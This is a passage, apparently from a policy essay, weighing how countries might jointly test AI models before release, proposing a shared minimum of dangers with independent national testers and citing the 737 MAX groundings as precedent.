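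On these figures, the safest rule would be to require a model to pass all five tests before release anywhere. But each country could then block every other country's models, and some would do so for commercial reasons. The tests would also be less independent than the calculation assumes, because testers read the same research and often use the same public benchmarks.

A shared minimum with separate testers would keep some of the protection that separate national checks provide. Countries would agree on which dangers a developer must rule out, two or more institutes would design their own tests for each danger, and failing any test would trigger a joint investigation. Each government could also withdraw its acceptance. China, the EU and Canada had all accepted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX in some form, but they still grounded the aircraft before the United States did.
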